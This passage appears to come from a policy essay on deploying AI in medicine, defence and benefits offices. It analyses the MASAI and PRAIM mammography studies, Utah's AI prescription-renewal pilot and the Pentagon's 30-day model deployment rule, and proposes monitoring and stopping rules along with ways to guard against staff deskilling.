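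Breast screening is well suited to such a trial. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each scan, but many countries have too few radiologists to do this, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. Sweden's MASAI trial tested whether software could safely remove most second readings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results.

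Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers. In the AI group, the software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. A radiologist still looked at every scan, so the trial didn't test the software working alone.

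The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years if no further screening follows. This measure avoids the selective-labels problem because it includes cancers in women whom the radiologists did not recall.

| | AI-supported | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
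| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

The trial's margin allowed up to 20% more interval cancers with AI, or roughly one more for every 2,800 women screened. The measured rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the new chain narrowly passed. The trial showed that the new chain is at most slightly worse on this measure, with a little over half the reading work. It didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, so AusDoc's headline overstates the result.

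The increase in cancers found at screening is harder to interpret. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Some would have become dangerous later, and others might never have caused any trouble, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* treats the increase as early detection of dangerous cancers, because most of the additional ones were small and invasive and hadn't reached the lymph nodes. That is encouraging but not decisive, since harmless cancers are often small too. The sensitivity figure doesn't settle the question either, because it counts every cancer found at screening as a success. Later screening rounds would help, because if the software is finding dangerous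 cancers early, radiologists should find fewer in the same women next time.

The researchers also checked for harm during the trial. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, AI-supported screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.1 for standard reading, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The difference wasn't yet statistically significant, but it was enough to show that detection hadn't fallen. The final results on interval cancers came almost five years after the first woman joined. Many Swedish regions have now started to use AI in screening.

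Germany's PRAIM study was much larger, with more than 460,000 women, but the researchers didn't randomise it, and radiologists chose whether to use the software. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists found about 18% more cancers per woman screened when they used it, without recalling more women. They may have read more carefully when they chose the software, or used it more for certain scans, and statistical adjustment can correct only for recorded differences. PRAIM is therefore weaker evidence that the software caused the improvement, but better evidence that it works in ordinary clinics, because over a hundred radiologists used it as they liked.

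### Utah's automated prescriptions

Utah is trying a staged release. In January 2026, the state let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. State and federal law don't allow this, but Utah waived its own rules and the federal drug regulator signalled that it wouldn't intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

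A patient proves her identity, photographs her pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and changes in her health. The AI then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases of physician review. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards. From then on, they check 5–10% each month.

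This order is sensible, but the samples are small. If physicians found no dangerous renewal among the first 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. If they found none among all 1,250, it could still be as high as 0.24%, or about one in 400. Doctronic would have to process almost 290,000 more renewals, with physicians checking 10% of them, to rule out a rate of one in 10,000.

The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but doesn't set a score that Doctronic must reach before moving to the next phase. The state can end the pilot at any time for any reason. Officials would still be deciding what counts as good enough after they have seen the results, whereas the Swedish researchers had fixed their margin beforehand.

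In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a lab result. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to physicians, who thought it had been too cautious in 31% of them.

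Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that a second physician reviewed only the recommendations the first had not approved, and that at least one of the two approved 97% of all recommendations. The first physician had approved 91%, and the second review could not lower that figure. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has since started an independent review.

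In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, who might otherwise stay on an unsuitable drug for years. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal.

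That answers the worry about the first phase but not about the later ones. The underlying disagreement is about how clinicians renew prescriptions now. Doctronic claims in its proposal that they often do so without any contact with the patient, while the board describes a careful reassessment each time. Both could be right if the board is describing what clinicians should do and Doctronic is describing what they usually do. The state considered ordinary practice in its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), when it examined whether the AI should need access to patients' full health records. It could test this directly by giving the independent reviewers a few hundred ordinary renewals from Utah clinics, mixed in with the AI's.

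In October, a physician still had to approve every renewal, according to the Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). Utah has dropped two drugs from the list, and its newer pilots suggest it learned something from the dispute. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), Nolla Health, whose AI has prescribed acne creams and gels in Utah since October, met the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Two other companies need written approval before they reduce human oversight.

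### New models within 30 days

The Pentagon has chosen a much faster schedule. In a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed officials to make the latest AI models deployable within 30 days of public release (Department of War, 2026). He made this a primary criterion for buying models and said "blockers" must be removed in areas including testing and certification. "The risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," he wrote. An official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the department had recently integrated a Google model within four days of its release.

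One argument for moving quickly is that new models often fix old ones' mistakes, so soldiers who wait a year for approval spend that year using a worse tool. Thirty days is plenty of time to test a model that drafts emails. It is also long enough to run a target-ranking model on thousands of past cases, and perhaps to shadow-run it in an exercise, provided the test cases and testers are ready when the model arrives.

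An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, welcomed the removal of some old barriers but argued that nobody in the Pentagon can independently evaluate these models on the scale required. Hegseth cut the staff of its operational testing office by about half in 2025, and the department relies on benchmarks provided by suppliers. The article also argued that rushed evaluation could slow adoption, because soldiers avoid systems they don't trust.

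Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, found similar gaps. It surveyed officials from ten military AI projects, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). The division that oversees responsible use had filled three of its ten posts (Military Times, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026).

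In June, President Trump ordered national security agencies to test their AI systems and develop standard testing methods (The White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). A 30-day limit could become reasonable for many uses if the agencies build that capacity, but without it, a deadline mostly leads them to skip tests.

### Monitoring and stopping rules

An ordinary office faces a smaller version of this problem whenever its supplier updates the model. Two versions with the same error rate can decide many cases differently. If the claims office's old and new versions each get 1,000 claims a year wrong, but only 500 of those claims are the same, the update will change the answer for 1,000 claimants a year.

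The office should therefore treat each update as a new system. It can rerun its past cases, shadow-run the new version for a few weeks, and have people examine the claims where the two versions differ. The contract should forbid unannounced changes and keep the old version available. TechTarget quotes Michelle Mello, a Stanford health-law scholar, warning that suppliers may make big changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it first received. One of Doctronic's founders has already said that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If it does, physicians will so far have reviewed only a version that patients no longer use.

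Between updates, the best check is to have caseworkers re-decide a random sample of claims without seeing the machine's decisions. Suppose they re-decide 200 a month, and the office raises an alarm if the machine got 30 or more wrong. If we ignore reviewers' mistakes, a machine that still errs on 10% of claims would set off a false alarm in fewer than 2% of months. If its error rate rose to 15%, the office would have a slightly better than even chance of noticing in any one month, and about a 90% chance within three. At $60 a claim, the reviews would cost $144,000 a year, a quarter of what the machine saves.

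Counting appeals takes no extra work and can reveal a fault sooner than the monthly sample does. A sudden run of successful appeals about the same rule, a week after an update, is a good reason to investigate even if the monthly sample looks normal. A fall in appeals is only weak evidence that the system is working well, because claimants may have given up.

The office should write down in advance what will make it stop or restrict the machine. Otherwise, managers who have spent a year defending the purchase will find reasons to wait for another month's figures. The rules might look like this.

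| Warning sign | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the monthly sample | 30 or more out of 200 | Caseworkers decide every claim the machine would refuse |
| Successful appeals | Twice the usual number in a month | A supervisor re-decides 100 recent refusals within a week |
| Errors on recent immigrants' claims | Above the caseworkers' old rate in two successive quarters | Caseworkers take those claims back |
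| Grave error, such as cutting off a dying person's income | One | The machine stops until the office finds the cause |
| Unannounced change to the model | Any | The supplier restores the old version |

Trials need a stopping rule too. If researchers check the results ten times during a trial and declare a winner the first time the difference is significant at the 5% level, they have roughly a 19% chance of finding a difference when none exists. They can check early, as the Swedish team did, but they have to plan for it.

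### Why going back gets harder

A stopping rule works only if somebody can take over the machine's work. Suppose the claims office dismissed all ten of its caseworkers and then had to switch the machine off. If hiring and training replacements took six months, 5,000 claims would pile up, about 4,000 of them from eligible people. Ten new caseworkers could only keep pace with incoming claims, so the backlog would remain until the office hired more, and a manager who knew this would be tempted to leave a faulty machine running.

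Those who stay may also get worse at the work. In the Polish colonoscopy study, after doctors had started using AI, they found fewer precancerous growths when working without it than they had before. Each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 examinations. The study compared the three months before AI was introduced with the three months after, so any loss of skill happened quickly.

A randomised experiment suggests that AI can also stop beginners from acquiring skills. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming tool, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The experiment covered only one short task, and participants who asked the AI for explanations tended to learn more than those who just had it write the code. But a trainee caseworker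 who only approves a machine's proposals is in a similar position to the developers who let the AI do the work.

Staff may leave even if an automated system doesn't replace them. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that an executive at Intermountain Health, a Utah hospital group, expects up to 40% of today's healthcare providers to retire by 2035. He sees AI as a way to make up for the shortage. It may be, but hospitals that use it instead of training successors will have no one to take over if it fails.

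Loss of skill can also distort the monitoring. If the remaining caseworkers' error rate rises from 12% to 15%, a machine whose error rate has risen from 10% to 14% will still look better than they do. The office should keep comparing the machine's error rate with the 12% measured before the change, and should occasionally test its reviewers on claims whose answers it already knows.

The monthly sample can help preserve caseworkers' skills. Re-deciding 200 claims a month occupies two or three caseworkers, who stay experienced and can train others. The machine normally refuses about 203 claims a month, so if its refusals become unreliable, these caseworkers can stop sampling and decide nearly all of those claims themselves while the machine continues to approve the rest. If its approvals become unreliable, two or three caseworkers can't decide all 833 claims a month, so the office will need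 to have arranged in advance for help from former caseworkers or another agency's staff.
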